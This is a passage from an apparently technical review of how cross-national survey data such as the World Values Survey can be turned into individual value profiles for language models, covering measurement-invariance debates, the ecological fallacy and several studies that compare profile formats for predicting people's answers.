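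The interview method may also affect how often people agree. Villar expected more agreement when an interviewer asks the questions than when people fill in a form, and found partial support for this. In wave 7, Canadians filled in a web questionnaire while most other respondents spoke to an interviewer, so part of any difference on these questions could come from the method. The weaker answer labels in Villar's data led to more extreme answers but not to more agreement.

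Questions that force a choice avoid the problem of respondents who tend to agree with any statement. A respondent who has to choose between free speech and stable prices cannot say yes to both. None of the ten measures behind the Inglehart-Welzel map is an agree-or-disagree question, which is a strength of the map. However, the questions on God, abortion and homosexuality use ten-point scales, so a preference for extreme answers can still change a country's position on the map.

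### The dispute over the WVS indices

Researchers have argued for a decade about whether countries' scores on the two axes of the map and their successors are comparable. Much of the argument concerns the index of emancipative values, which Welzel developed from the self-expression axis. The index measures how much people want freedom and equal opportunities. It combines twelve questions in four components: autonomy (the qualities people want in children), choice (divorce, abortion and homosexuality), equality (women's education, jobs and political leadership) and voice (free speech and a say in decisions).

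In 2016, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested these indices, including both axes of the map, on WVS data from 1981 to 2014. They concluded that the scores were mostly not comparable, except among a few rich Western societies. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, cite this result as a problem for researchers who use the WVS to judge language models. But according to Sokolov, the part of the test on emancipative values covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, and in three of those it included only one country.

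Sokolov ran a fuller test on all ten zones and reached the same conclusion. The index lacked even configural invariance, the lowest level. In every zone, at least one question had a loading that was very low, statistically insignificant or negative. A negative loading means that people who gave the supposedly emancipative answer tended to have weaker emancipative values. One component, covering divorce, abortion and homosexuality, did pass. Answers to its questions were correlated everywhere, and it met the higher levels of invariance in all WVS countries under a newer method that allows small differences in loadings and intercepts. Sokolov acknowledges that it is still uncertain whether this method is strict enough.

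Welzel and Inglehart had already replied to Alemán and Woods that such tests miss the point. They treat their index as a total score, to which each part contributes something different, so the parts need not agree. A decathlon score, for example, is meaningful even if good runners are often poor throwers. Welzel and Inglehart also argued that their indices describe societies more than individuals, and that they explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation between about 100 countries in matters such as economic development and the quality of institutions. In a response on Rudnev's website, *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel (2016) gives these "external linkages" more weight than agreement among the questions.

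If an index is treated as a sum, like a decathlon score, its questions need not correlate, but each must still mean the same thing in every country. If a translation changes a question's meaning, that country's total is no longer comparable with the others, however the index is defined.

The appeal to outside correlations has a similar weakness. If people in poorer countries were more likely to agree with any statement, they would score lower on equality, and the index would correlate with wealth even if attitudes to women were the same everywhere. Sokolov tested how much such errors might matter by correlating acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality with willingness to fight for one's country. Correcting for measurement error weakened the correlation only from −0.50 to −0.44, which suggests that the WVS averages contain a good deal of real information. However, the acceptance questions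 were the most comparable component, and the errors in the others could be larger.

A strong correlation for a whole index also does not show that all its parts work. In Sokolov's data, the full index correlated at 0.83 with a measure of effective democracy, but the choice component alone reached 0.81. Autonomy and voice correlated at 0.57 and 0.58.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues made a stronger argument for Welzel's side in *Non-invariance?* (2023, first published online in 2021). They argue that invariance tests often fail because answer scales have a top and a bottom and countries' averages differ. Suppose everyone answers by the same rule, value minus 2, but the lowest possible answer is 1. In a permissive country, people with values of 5 and 7 answer 3 and 5, so the answer rises by one point for each point of the value. In a traditional country, people with values of 1 and 3 both have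 to answer 1, so the answer doesn't rise with the value and the loading appears to be zero. The test would report that the two countries understand the question differently when they don't.

This could happen in many cases in the WVS data. For instance, nearly all Jordanians called religion very important, so their answers vary too little to correlate much with anything else. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that people misunderstood a question.

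The arithmetic also does not show that respondents understood the question in the same way, and it can hardly explain all the failures. Sokolov found different patterns of loadings even among the three groups of rich Western countries, where emancipative values are highest. A limit on the scale should also pull a loading towards zero, and how it would make a loading negative is less obvious. The limit is unrelated to the Vietnamese and Albanian mistranslations.

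Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that checking an index against outside facts already assumes that countries' scores are comparable, and gave two examples in which ignoring a lack of comparability distorts the conclusions. Fischer and colleagues accepted in a separate commentary, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, that researchers can apply invariance tests too narrowly. But they used simulations and the WVS choice component to show that a correlation can match the theory and still be biased, so even the component that did best in Sokolov's test has this problem. Welzel's group answered in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof of its point about limited scales.

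The proof supports a narrower claim than the title of the 2021 article, which calls non-invariance "an overstated problem". Welzel's group has good grounds for saying that a test may fail even when the questions are comparable. But after a failed test, anyone comparing Egypt with Sweden needs more than the outside correlations to show that the questions work alike in both countries.

### Single answers, index scores and map positions

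A profile made of separate value statements avoids the dispute about indices because it is not meant to place people on a common scale. But each question still has to mean the same thing in every country. Researchers cannot test this invariance with a single question, so they have to assume it. Their only safeguard is to read the translation and compare the answers with those to related questions.

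How much this matters depends on who is being compared. If the wording leads everyone in Jordan to answer a point lower, a Jordanian who rates divorce 7 still accepts it more than one who rates it 3, but comparing either with a Swede is riskier. A language model given the statement "I rate divorce 3 out of 10" implicitly makes a cross-country comparison, because it interprets the 3 using whatever sense of the scale it learned from mostly English text. Adding that the national average is, for example, 4 would indicate that this person is only slightly stricter than is typical in their country.

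Index scores are hard to defend in an individual's profile. The critics deny that the emancipative values index measures the same thing in every country. Its creators say it captures patterns that exist mainly, and sometimes only, at the level of whole societies. Neither view supports telling a model that a particular Kenyan has an emancipative values score of 0.4. That person's answers to the index's twelve questions would be more informative and would not imply a common scale.

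The choice component is the safest index score for comparing countries, subject to the doubts Fischer and colleagues raise. It is not available for every country. In wave 6, the surveys in Egypt and Kuwait left out at least one of its questions, probably because the subject was too sensitive there.

The Inglehart-Welzel map is most trustworthy for comparing countries with similar languages and histories. Large contrasts, such as between Sweden and Egypt, probably reflect real differences, since they agree with much else that is known about those countries. The exact distances are much less certain, and a developer should not treat a half-unit gap between a Muslim and a Buddhist country as a measured fact. The same caution applies to a model's position on the map, because its answers have an intercept too, and nobody has shown that a model uses a ten-point scale the way people in any country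 do.

Switching surveys helps only in part. Wightman and colleagues use the European Social Survey, whose 21 questions on basic values have reached metric invariance in some tests. Metric invariance allows researchers to compare how values relate to age or education in different countries, but not to compare the countries' average values. The survey also covers only Europe and Israel, so developers cannot use it to build a profile of a Peruvian or a Kenyan.

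## From national averages to individual profiles

Even if every survey question meant the same thing everywhere, a country's average would be a poor predictor of any one citizen's answers. In wave 7 of the WVS, Americans rated religion as more important on average than Germans did. But if we pair one American with one German at random, using the unweighted counts, the American rates religion as more important in only 49 percent of pairs. The German rates it as more important in 27 percent, and the two give the same answer in 24 percent.

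### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures that describe groups. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) gives the classic demonstration, using the 1930 United States census. Across the nine census divisions, which are large regions such as New England, those with a higher share of foreign-born residents tended to have less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.62). But foreign-born individuals were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country, at about 9.9 percent compared with 3.1 percent (a correlation of 0.12). Immigrants had probably settled mostly in regions where other people were more literate.

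A correlation between group averages can also have the right sign but be far from the correct size for individuals. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.95 across the nine divisions and 0.77 across the states, but only 0.20 across individuals. Robinson showed that combining small areas into larger ones usually makes the correlation stronger, so averages for "Latin America" or "the Middle East" could mislead even more than national ones.

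An equation connects the levels. Rearranged to give the correlation among individuals, it is

r = hₓ × hᵧ × r(between) + √(1 − hₓ²) × √(1 − hᵧ²) × r(within)

Here r(between) is the correlation across group averages, r(within) is the average correlation inside the groups, and hₓ² and hᵧ² are the shares of the variation in each answer that lie between groups. Suppose countries account for 15 percent of the variation in each of two answers, and the answers correlate at 0.8 across national averages but at 0.1 within countries. The correlation among individuals is then 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.1, or about 0.2. A developer who saw only the national figures would expect the two opinions to go together in most people, but they are only weakly related among individuals.

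### How much of the variation lies between countries

The share of variation between countries therefore matters. To calculate it for one question, researchers split the total variance of the answers into the variance of the national averages and the average variance within countries. In the raw WVS counts for the United States, Germany and Jordan, with each country counting equally, 39 percent of the variance in answers about the importance of religion is between countries. Without Jordan, where nearly everyone gave the same answer, the figure is 4 percent. Estimates of how much nationality matters depend heavily on which countries and questions are included.

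Published estimates range from about 2 percent to 36 percent for the same reason. A meta-analysis of 558 studies that used the psychologist Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture found that about 80 percent of the variation was within countries. Among 144,857 workers from 31 language groups, language group explained 7 to 17 percent of the variation in personal values and 3 to 12 percent of the variation in personality traits, which few people would call cultural.

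Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three large datasets: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and WVS respondents in 62 countries. People in different countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most. Values related to autonomy, close relationships and competence ranked high everywhere. Only conformity seemed a good candidate for a value that members of a culture share and that sets them apart from other cultures. Fischer and Schwartz also ruled out two other explanations for the agreement, that people use answer scales differently and that they compare themselves with those around them.

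Other researchers think such figures understate how much nations matter. *On "Nationology"* (Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, 2021) argues that culture is by definition collective, and that averaging removes random noise to leave a country's central tendencies. Averaging does greatly reduce noise. If each answer contains a random error of about one point, the error in an average of 1,200 answers is only about 0.03 points. Noise also inflates the variation within countries. Suppose that 10 percent of the variance lies between countries and that half of the remaining 90 percent is random error. Without the error, the countries' share would be 10 out of 55, or 18 percent. There is also evidence from regions, since those in the same country often end up together when researchers sort them by their average values.

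These are good reasons to treat a national average as a fact about a nation, but not as a description of a citizen, because averaging also removes the real differences between people.

### What a person's country explains about their match with a model

Wightman and colleagues studied the role of country differently, by asking how closely individual Europeans' answers match those of language models. They used the 2023–2024 round of the European Social Survey, which has 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They put its 47 questions on values and opinions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They asked each model every question 20 times in English and kept its most frequent answer. They dropped questions that at least one model always refused to answer, such as the one about its position on the left–right political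 scale.

For each question, they measured the match between a person and a model as

match = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

A person's alignment score with a model is the average match over all the questions. The average score across everyone in the survey ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the model.

The researchers then tried to predict each person's score from country alone, from 15 other characteristics such as education, job, income, religion and age, or from all 16 together. They tested the predictions on respondents they had held back. Country alone explained 7.3 percent of the variation in scores for Mistral Large, 27.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15 and 22 percent for the other models. This was about as much as the other 15 characteristics explained together, or more. All 16 together explained between 27.8 percent (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8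 percent (Claude Opus 4.7), so most of the variation remained unexplained for every model.

Demographic differences between countries explained little of the variation in their average scores. Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and so on. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.032 to 0.029, and for the other models it also changed little. The gap in average score was 0.09 between Sweden, the country closest to the models, and Bulgaria, the furthest, compared with 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims and 0.01 between women and men. People with more education and money were generally closer to the models.

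Country explained much less for the GPT and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium on the 21 questions about basic values than on the full set. These 21 questions ask how much respondents resemble someone who, for example, wants to be rich or follows rules. The full set also includes topics such as income differences, the European Union and adoption by same-sex couples. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to questions on such topics may mainly capture a country's politics and media. Two people who both believe in equal opportunities may well disagree about adoption, and where they live probably affects how they answer.

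Country explains 7.3 to 27.8 percent of the variation in how close Europeans are to a model, which is different from the share of their values that depends on nationality. If a model answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, a person who answers 2 and a person who answers 8 get the same score, although they disagree with each other more than either does with the model. The share that country explains also varies almost fourfold between models, even though the same people answered the same questions throughout. Part of this may be due to how the models use the scale. Mistral Large, with the lowest figure, often chose the middle of the scale, so a person's closeness to it partly depends on whether they avoid extreme answers. The study does show that knowing someone's country is far from enough to predict how close they are to a model, and that other demographic details don't replace it.

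### The reverse error and the cultural map

Inferring group patterns from individual ones can also be a mistake. Someone who knew only that immigrants in 1930 were less likely to be literate than other people would have expected more illiteracy in regions with many immigrants. Robinson's regional figures contradict this.

Welzel and Inglehart complained about this kind of error when they defended the WVS indices as measures of societies more than of individuals. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), who include Welzel, argue more broadly in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* that comparing societies and comparing people's minds are separate traditions with different principles and goals, and that confusing them holds research back.

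If that is right, it counts against using the Inglehart-Welzel map to describe individuals. The 70 percent figure for its two axes applies to national averages and can't simply be carried over to people, because the share of variation the axes capture depends on how strongly the measures correlate. Suppose each axis summarises five measures, any two of which correlate at 0.625, and measures on different axes are unrelated. Each axis then captures (1 + 4 × 0.625) / 5, or 70 percent, of the variation in its five measures. Individuals' answers usually correlate more weakly than national averages do. With a correlation of 0.15, the share would be (1 + 4 × 0.15) / 5, or 32 percent. Two axes would capture 20 percent even if all ten measures were unrelated.

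In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite the figure correctly, as 70 to 75 percent of the variance between countries, and then use the two axes to sort about 94,000 individual respondents into four groups:

| | Survival | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 41.0% | 12.8% |
| Secular-rational | 17.2% | 29.0% |

Ghate and colleagues describe the two axes as orthogonal, or independent. If that were true among individuals, about 31 percent of people would be in the traditional and survival group and 19 percent in the secular and self-expression group. The real shares are each 10 points higher, so people who are more secular also tend to be more self-expressive. The way the researchers scored individuals may have contributed to this correlation, and so may differences between countries with different numbers of respondents. Still, axes that are independent across countries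 may be correlated across individuals.

The sorting probably did little harm here. Ghate and colleagues used the four groups to choose a varied set of respondents, and their profiles contained about 200 of each person's own statements. A developer who told a model only that someone was "traditional and survival-oriented" would rely much more heavily on the axes. Before doing that, the developer should repeat the analysis on individual people's answers, within single countries, and check that the same questions still correlate.

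### Three ways to make profiles

A developer who wants to simulate a country's people can give everyone the same national profile, draw each answer separately from the national percentages, or copy whole respondents from the microdata.

The first method gives every simulated person the country's average or most common answers, but hardly anyone may match that whole profile. If 60 percent of people give the majority answer to each of ten unrelated yes-or-no questions, only 0.6 percent (0.6¹⁰) give the majority answer to all ten, or about seven people in a sample of 1,200. A typical respondent is in the minority on four of the ten questions.

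The share would be larger if the answers were related, and could reach 60 percent if the same people were always in the majority. It would also be about 60 percent if the ten questions were unrelated but 95 percent of people gave the majority answer to each, so a single profile is less misleading where people largely agree. Numerical averages can be more misleading than majority answers. If half a country rates divorce 1 out of 10 and the other half rates it 10, the average is 5.5, which is far from anyone's view.

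Drawing each answer separately restores the disagreement on every question but loses the links between answers. Suppose 60 percent of a country's people call religion important and 60 percent reject homosexuality. With separate draws, 24 percent of the simulated people (40 percent of the 60 percent who are religious) would be religious and accept homosexuality. In the real country the figure could easily be 10 percent, because religious people are more likely to reject homosexuality. The table shows what each method would produce in that case.

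| | Real population | Same majority profile for everyone | Separate draws | Whole respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious, rejecting | 50% | 100% | 36% | about 50% |
| Religious, accepting | 10% | 0% | 24% | about 10% |
| Not religious, rejecting | 10% | 0% | 24% | about 10% |
| Not religious, accepting | 30% | 0% | 16% | about 30% |

Drawing each answer separately reproduces both national percentages, so checking against published figures would not reveal an error. But among the simulated religious citizens, 40 percent (24 out of 60) accept homosexuality, when in reality 17 percent (10 out of 60) do.

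A developer can copy whole respondents by picking rows from the microdata at random, with probabilities proportional to the survey weights, and using all of each person's answers. Someone with a weight of 1.3 is twice as likely to be picked as someone with a weight of 0.65. Apart from chance variation, this keeps the national percentages, the disagreement among respondents, and the links between questions that the same people answered.

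Using whole respondents as profiles has drawbacks too. A sample of 1,200 people misses many rare combinations of views, and a developer who draws 12,000 profiles from it will use each person ten times on average. The profiles also carry over any mistranslated or careless answers, and they can be long, which may make them harder for models to use. Ghate and colleagues combined the statements of 18 selected respondents with invented preferences about style, and tested six models as judges of which of two replies a user would prefer. Given the full profile, the best models chose correctly less than 75 percent of the time, compared with more than 99 percent when they received only the relevant preferences. The higher figure is partly a result of the design, because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly with the relevant preferences alone. They also chose the 18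 respondents for variety, so the profiles are useful for testing whether a model can adapt to different people but not for estimating how common such people are.

### When only national percentages are available

Developers who use GlobalOpinionQA or published tables can't copy individual respondents, so they have only the first two methods. Drawing each answer separately works well for a single question, because there are no links between answers to preserve. For two or more questions, the percentages don't determine how often particular answers occur together. In the example, anywhere from zero to 40 percent of people could be religious but accepting.

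A partial solution is to borrow the links between answers from a country that does have microdata. In the example, religious people who reject homosexuality outnumber those who accept it by 5 to 1, while among people who aren't religious the ratio is 1 to 3. The odds of rejection are therefore 15 times as high among the religious. Suppose that a neighbouring country has published only percentages, with 80 percent of people religious and 70 percent rejecting homosexuality. Drawing the two answers separately would make 24 percent of profiles both religious and accepting. Keeping the odds of rejection 15 times as high among the religious would lower that share to about 15 percent.

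The second estimate is better only if the two opinions are linked about as strongly in both countries. Sokolov's tests of the emancipative values index are a reason for caution, because answers to its questions were correlated differently in different parts of the world. Borrowing a link from a similar country is probably safer than assuming none when the link is as familiar as the one between religion and sexual morality. For less familiar pairs of questions, a developer has little way of knowing whether borrowing is safer.

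### Do steered models keep the links between answers?

A language model might supply the missing links, because it has learned from a lot of text in which people express several opinions together. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models reproduce such patterns. It compared two ways of steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The first was a prompt telling the model to answer as, for example, "a person born and raised in the Federal Republic of Germany". The second was OpinionGPT, a set of add-ons for the same model, each trained on posts from a Reddit forum for one group, such as one where people ask Germans questions.

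They simulated ten groups: men, women, people over 30, older people, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, people from the Middle East, liberals and conservatives. For each group they collected 500 answers to each of 193 questions from wave 7 of the WVS, and compared them with the weighted answers of the matching respondents. In the human data, liberals were people who placed themselves at 1 to 3 on a ten-point left-right scale, and conservatives were those who placed themselves at 8 to 10.

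On single questions, OpinionGPT was closer to the human answers than the persona prompts were, with an average distance of 0.198 compared with 0.219 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both methods beat the unsteered model for every group, except that the persona prompts did not beat it for liberals.

To compare the links between questions, Williams and colleagues used the 175 questions whose answers have a natural order. They calculated each group's average answer to each question, and then how strongly each pair of questions correlated across the ten groups. For example, if the groups that rate religion as more important also tend to show more respect for authority, those two questions have a positive correlation. This gave 15,225 correlations for the human answers and as many for each steering method. They compared each method's list of correlations with the human list in two ways. The pattern score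 is the correlation between the two lists, which gets closer to 1 the more they agree on which pairs of questions go together most strongly. The typical error (the root mean square error) measures how far apart the correlations in the two lists are, so lower is better. They repeated the test with the questions merged into 12 topics.

| | Pattern score, questions | Typical error, questions | Pattern score, topics | Typical error, topics |
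|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Human averages, shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

The last two rows show what no match and a nearly perfect match look like. Both methods are much closer to no match on the pattern score. The two halves of the human sample agree almost perfectly, so random variation in the survey can't explain the methods' failure.

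Williams and colleagues conclude that persona prompts preserve the links between questions slightly better, even though OpinionGPT is closer on single questions. The advantage is clear for links between topics, but for links between individual questions it depends on the measure, since OpinionGPT has the lower typical error there. The researchers suggest that OpinionGPT's separately trained add-ons may have become inconsistent with one another, whereas the persona prompts all use one model. A good match on each question did not produce a good match on how the questions relate, and a developer who checks only single questions could easily miss this.

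The results may not apply to larger models. Phi-3 Mini was very sensitive to the order of the options. When Williams and colleagues reversed the order, the average answer changed by about 0.2 of the scale, as large as the average distance from the human answers. They reduced the effect by using each order half the time, but a model whose answers depend so much on the layout of a question may not have clear views to correlate.

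The test also can't show which opinions go together in the same person, because its correlations are between the averages of ten groups. Inferring individual patterns from them would be an ecological fallacy. Several of the groups also overlap, since an American woman counts both as an American and as a woman. A model could get all 15,225 correlations right and still combine views on religion and sexual morality wrongly in its simulated Germans. The researchers could not test this because they asked for every answer separately, so no simulated person had more than one answer. Williams and colleagues propose having the model answer the whole questionnaire in sequence, with its earlier answers in view, and then comparing the links between answers within each simulated respondent with those in the WVS rows.

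## Writing a profile from one respondent's answers

Copying whole respondents from the microdata keeps each person's views together, but a language model can't do much with a row of codes. A developer has to turn the codes into text or another usable form, choose how many answers to include, and decide whether to interpret them. Several studies start from IndieValueCatalog, the collection of first-person statements that Jiang and colleagues made from the WVS.

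### From codes to sentences

Jiang and colleagues wrote a statement for each possible answer to 253 questions. For the question about how secure people feel, the top answer became "I feel very secure these days." The fine-grained version has 929 statements and keeps degrees such as "very" and "somewhat". The two-sided version merges answers that fall on the same side of a question, which leaves 567 statements, slightly more than two per question because some questions have more than two sides. In either version, each code in a respondent's row corresponds to one statement.

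Answers on ten-point scales lose the most detail. For example, Question 49 asks how satisfied people are with their life as a whole, from 1 (completely dissatisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied).

| Answer | Fine-grained statement | Two-sided statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | I'm very dissatisfied | I'm dissatisfied |
| 3–5 | I'm somewhat dissatisfied | I'm dissatisfied |
| 6–8 | I'm somewhat satisfied | I'm satisfied |
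| 9–10 | I'm very satisfied | I'm satisfied |

The fine-grained profile describes a respondent who answered 5 as somewhat dissatisfied, the same as one who answered 3. The two-sided profile gives that respondent the same description as one who answered 1. Both versions describe a respondent who answered 6, only one point higher, as satisfied. The scale has no exact middle, so a respondent who chose 5 may have meant "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied", and neither version has a statement for that.

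A developer could keep the number and write "I rate my satisfaction with life 5 out of 10". This preserves the answer exactly but leaves the model to interpret the scale, whereas the ready-made statements fix one interpretation for all respondents.

Four-point questions lose less detail. The fine-grained version can keep all four options, while the two-sided version merges neighbouring pairs. For US answers on the importance of religion, the two-sided version would combine the 859 people who chose "very important" with the 616 who chose "rather important".

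A profile omits any question the respondent didn't answer, even if they told the interviewer that they had no opinion on the subject. Only 15,819 people, or 17 percent, have a statement for every question. The statements are all in English, whatever the language of the interview, so they carry over any differences in translation.

### Predicting a person's other answers

Jiang and colleagues held back 39 questions, drawn from 13 topics, for their prediction test. They ran the test with three different sets of 39 questions and averaged the results over 800 people. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

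| Method | Information about the person | Two-sided | Fine-grained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 45.37 | 27.87 |
| GPT-4o | None | 54.79 | 33.06 |
| GPT-4o | Demographics | 60.31 | 40.69 |
| GPT-4o | 50 statements | 60.59 | – |
| GPT-4o | 200 statements | 63.46 | 35.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 200 statements | 54.34 | 37.97 |
| Most common answer worldwide | None | 64.95 | 48.70 |
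| Copy the most similar respondent | 200 statements | 69.83 | 53.51 |
| Vote among the most similar respondents | 200 statements | 73.73 | 59.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on WVS answers | 200 statements | 74.74 | 60.60 |

The profile clearly helped GPT-4o on two-sided statements. The first 50 statements raised its score by almost six points and the next 150 by about three. But even with 200 statements, GPT-4o did slightly worse than a rule that gives everyone in the world the same answers.

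The profile contained enough information for much better predictions. The voting method searches about 92,000 other respondents for those who share the most of a person's 200 known answers, then predicts that the person will give that group's most common answer to the test question. It was right 73.73 percent of the time, ten percentage points more than GPT-4o with the same 200 answers.

The vote has the advantage of using other people's answers to the test question, which GPT-4o doesn't have. GPT-4o's main weakness may have been in estimating which answers are common. Information about the person raised its score by 8.7 points over its guess without that information, about as much as the vote gained over the worldwide majority (8.8 points). However, a lower starting score is easier to improve, and some of GPT-4o's gain may have come from learning how survey respondents answer in general.

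Training removed the gap without any change to the profile. Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on up to 1,600 examples for each of the 253 questions, about 405,000 in all, and its score rose from 54.34 to 74.74 percent, only one point better than the vote. For a developer who only wants to fill in missing WVS answers, counting the answers of similar respondents works almost as well as training a language model.

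A language model is more useful for questions outside the survey, where there are no answers to count. This test doesn't show how well the trained model would handle those questions. The model's training included every test question, though with other people's answers, so it may have learned how answers to particular WVS questions are related without learning how to apply a person's values to a new subject.

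The fine-grained results are worse for GPT-4o. With 200 statements it scored 35.59 percent, five points below its score with demographics alone and 13 points below the worldwide majority. It is unclear why the statements helped so little. Predicting whether someone is "very" or "somewhat" satisfied requires knowing how strongly that person tends to answer, and GPT-4o may not have inferred this from the other statements.

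When trained on fine-grained answers, Llama scored 73.25 percent on the two-sided test, nearly as high as the 73.59 percent it scored when trained on two-sided answers alone. The two-sided training gave only 44.08 percent on the fine-grained test. Developers should therefore store the fine-grained answers, or preferably the original codes, because they can merge answers later but can't undo the merge.

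Accuracy also varied by topic and by group. Statements about happiness and ethical norms were easier to predict than those about the economy. For each of 13 demographic characteristics, Jiang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across groups, such as people with low, middle and high incomes. They then averaged the 13 results. One version of GPT-4o and the larger Llama-3.1-70B both predicted 63.7 percent of answers correctly, but GPT-4o's accuracy varied more between groups, with an average standard deviation of 2.87 points compared with 1.94 for Llama.

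All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may make better use of 200 statements.

### Raw answers or an interpretation

A list of 200 statements leaves the model to work out how a person's views fit together. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to do this first. Acting as a sociologist, Gemini summarised each respondent's answers in 14 short passages, one on demographic details and one on each of 13 topics, such as religion, migration or trust. It had a separate set of instructions for each passage. The researchers joined the passages into a profile and put it in the instructions of the model playing that person. They did this for 480 respondents, 40 from each of 12 countries.

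When the simulated people filled in the questionnaire again, 90.78 percent of their answers matched the originals. The profiles were based on those same answers, so this figure measures how much information survived the rewriting. The standard was also lenient, because an answer counted as correct if it fell in the right range. The score was lowest for economic questions, at 78.49 percent, probably because a short passage rarely records a position on a numerical scale.

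To test how well the profiles predict a respondent's answers, Wang and colleagues left one topic at a time out of the profile and asked about it. The interpreted profiles were right 57.4 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for a list of statements in the style of IndieValueCatalog. On 60 of the respondents, the researchers also tested invented life stories based on the survey answers, which scored 54.5 percent, and the unedited questions and answers, which scored 53.0 percent. None of these is a statistical baseline, such as guessing each country's most common answer, so the test shows which format predicts better but not whether any of them predicts well.

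The benefit of interpretation depended heavily on the country.

| Country | Statements | Interpreted profile | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 54.1% | 67.8% | 13.7 |
| United States | 50.6% | 61.7% | 11.1 |
| Germany | 58.1% | 67.1% | 9.0 |
| China | 57.6% | 58.9% | 1.3 |
| Kenya | 48.3% | 49.3% | 1.0 |
| Egypt | 58.2% | 58.3% | 0.1 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that interpretation helps most where a country's values are diverse and conflicting. Alternatively, Gemini may have learned more about Western countries from its training text and so make better inferences about people there. The results don't separate the two explanations. In either case, a developer building profiles of Egyptians or Kenyans would gain little from the interpretation step.

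The researchers also had eight simulated people and Gemini with no profile debate whether to accept newcomers, over 40 rounds. The unprofiled Gemini was the most welcoming throughout, while the simulated native-born American and Russian stayed below 50 on a 100-point scale of agreement. Two newer language models scored how faithfully the speakers reflected their survey answers and core values, giving the interpreted profiles 92 out of 100 and the lists of statements 81. Both did poorly at matching how such a person might talk, scoring 50 and 32.

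In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured how much information is lost when a person's ratings are summarized. Their data included American opinion surveys, moral judgments, and ratings of hate speech and of toxic chatbot replies, but not the WVS. One model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a short description of the values behind them. The researchers then trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from that description. They trained other copies of this second model to predict from the original ratings, from demographics, or with no information about the person.

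They measured a model's error by its average loss, which is high when the model gave the person's real rating a low probability. The useful information in a description is the amount by which it lowers that loss:

information = loss with nothing about the person − loss with the description

share kept = information in the description / information in the original ratings

On all four of their large datasets, the descriptions kept more than 70 percent of the useful information. The original ratings still predicted best.

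Wang and colleagues found instead that an interpretation of the answers worked better than the raw answers. The difference may come from training. Sorensen and colleagues trained a model for each format, so it could learn to use raw ratings. Wang's team only prompted the model, and a model without that training may struggle with a long list. Raw answers are therefore probably the better choice if a developer can train the model, and an interpretation may be better if the developer can only prompt it.

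Another advantage of an interpretation is that the person it describes can read and correct it. Checking a paragraph takes a minute, and few people would check a list of more than 200 statements. But an interpretation also adds the summarising model's assumptions. If a respondent accepts divorce and rejects abortion, a summary might call them "moderately traditional", and a reader could not recover either answer from that phrase. Keeping the original codes next to the summary preserves the answers.

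Individual descriptions may not always be necessary. Sorensen and colleagues also assigned each person to the best-fitting of a few ready-made descriptions. For the American opinion surveys and the toxicity ratings, eight descriptions predicted about as well as individual ones. Grouping people lost much more of the information for hate speech and moral judgments.

### Profiles made of numbers

A profile can also be a set of numbers. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to turn about 130 of a person's answers into 32 numbers and predict the rest of the answers from them. It used 5,652 American and British respondents from wave 7 and two-sided statements like those of Jiang's team. The 32 numbers have no individual meanings, unlike the two coordinates of the Inglehart-Welzel map.

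A second network turns the 32 numbers into a steering vector, a longer list of numbers that the researchers add to the internal calculations of a language model, Llama-3-8B, while it processes a question. The prompt therefore stays short however many questions the person has answered. The language model itself stayed unchanged. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the remaining answers of 848 people left out of the training. Contested questions are those on which at least about 29 percent of people took the less popular side.

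| Method | All questions | Contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with the person's answers in the prompt | 62.3% | 55.2% |
| Llama with the steering vector | 64.9% | 55.5% |
| Small network alone, without the person's numbers | 72.7% | 58.7% |
| Small network alone, with the person's numbers | 78.9% | 71.1% |

The steering vector beat the prompt by 2.6 points overall and tied with it on contested questions. But both did much worse than always giving the most common answer, which was right about 73 percent of the time. The small network did best, so the 32 numbers contain a lot of information about the person, but most of it didn't affect Llama's answers. Replacing an average person's numbers with the individual's own raised the small network's accuracy by 6.2 points and Llama's by only 1.6. In the IndieValueCatalog test, too, the untrained language model made poor use of a good enough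 profile.

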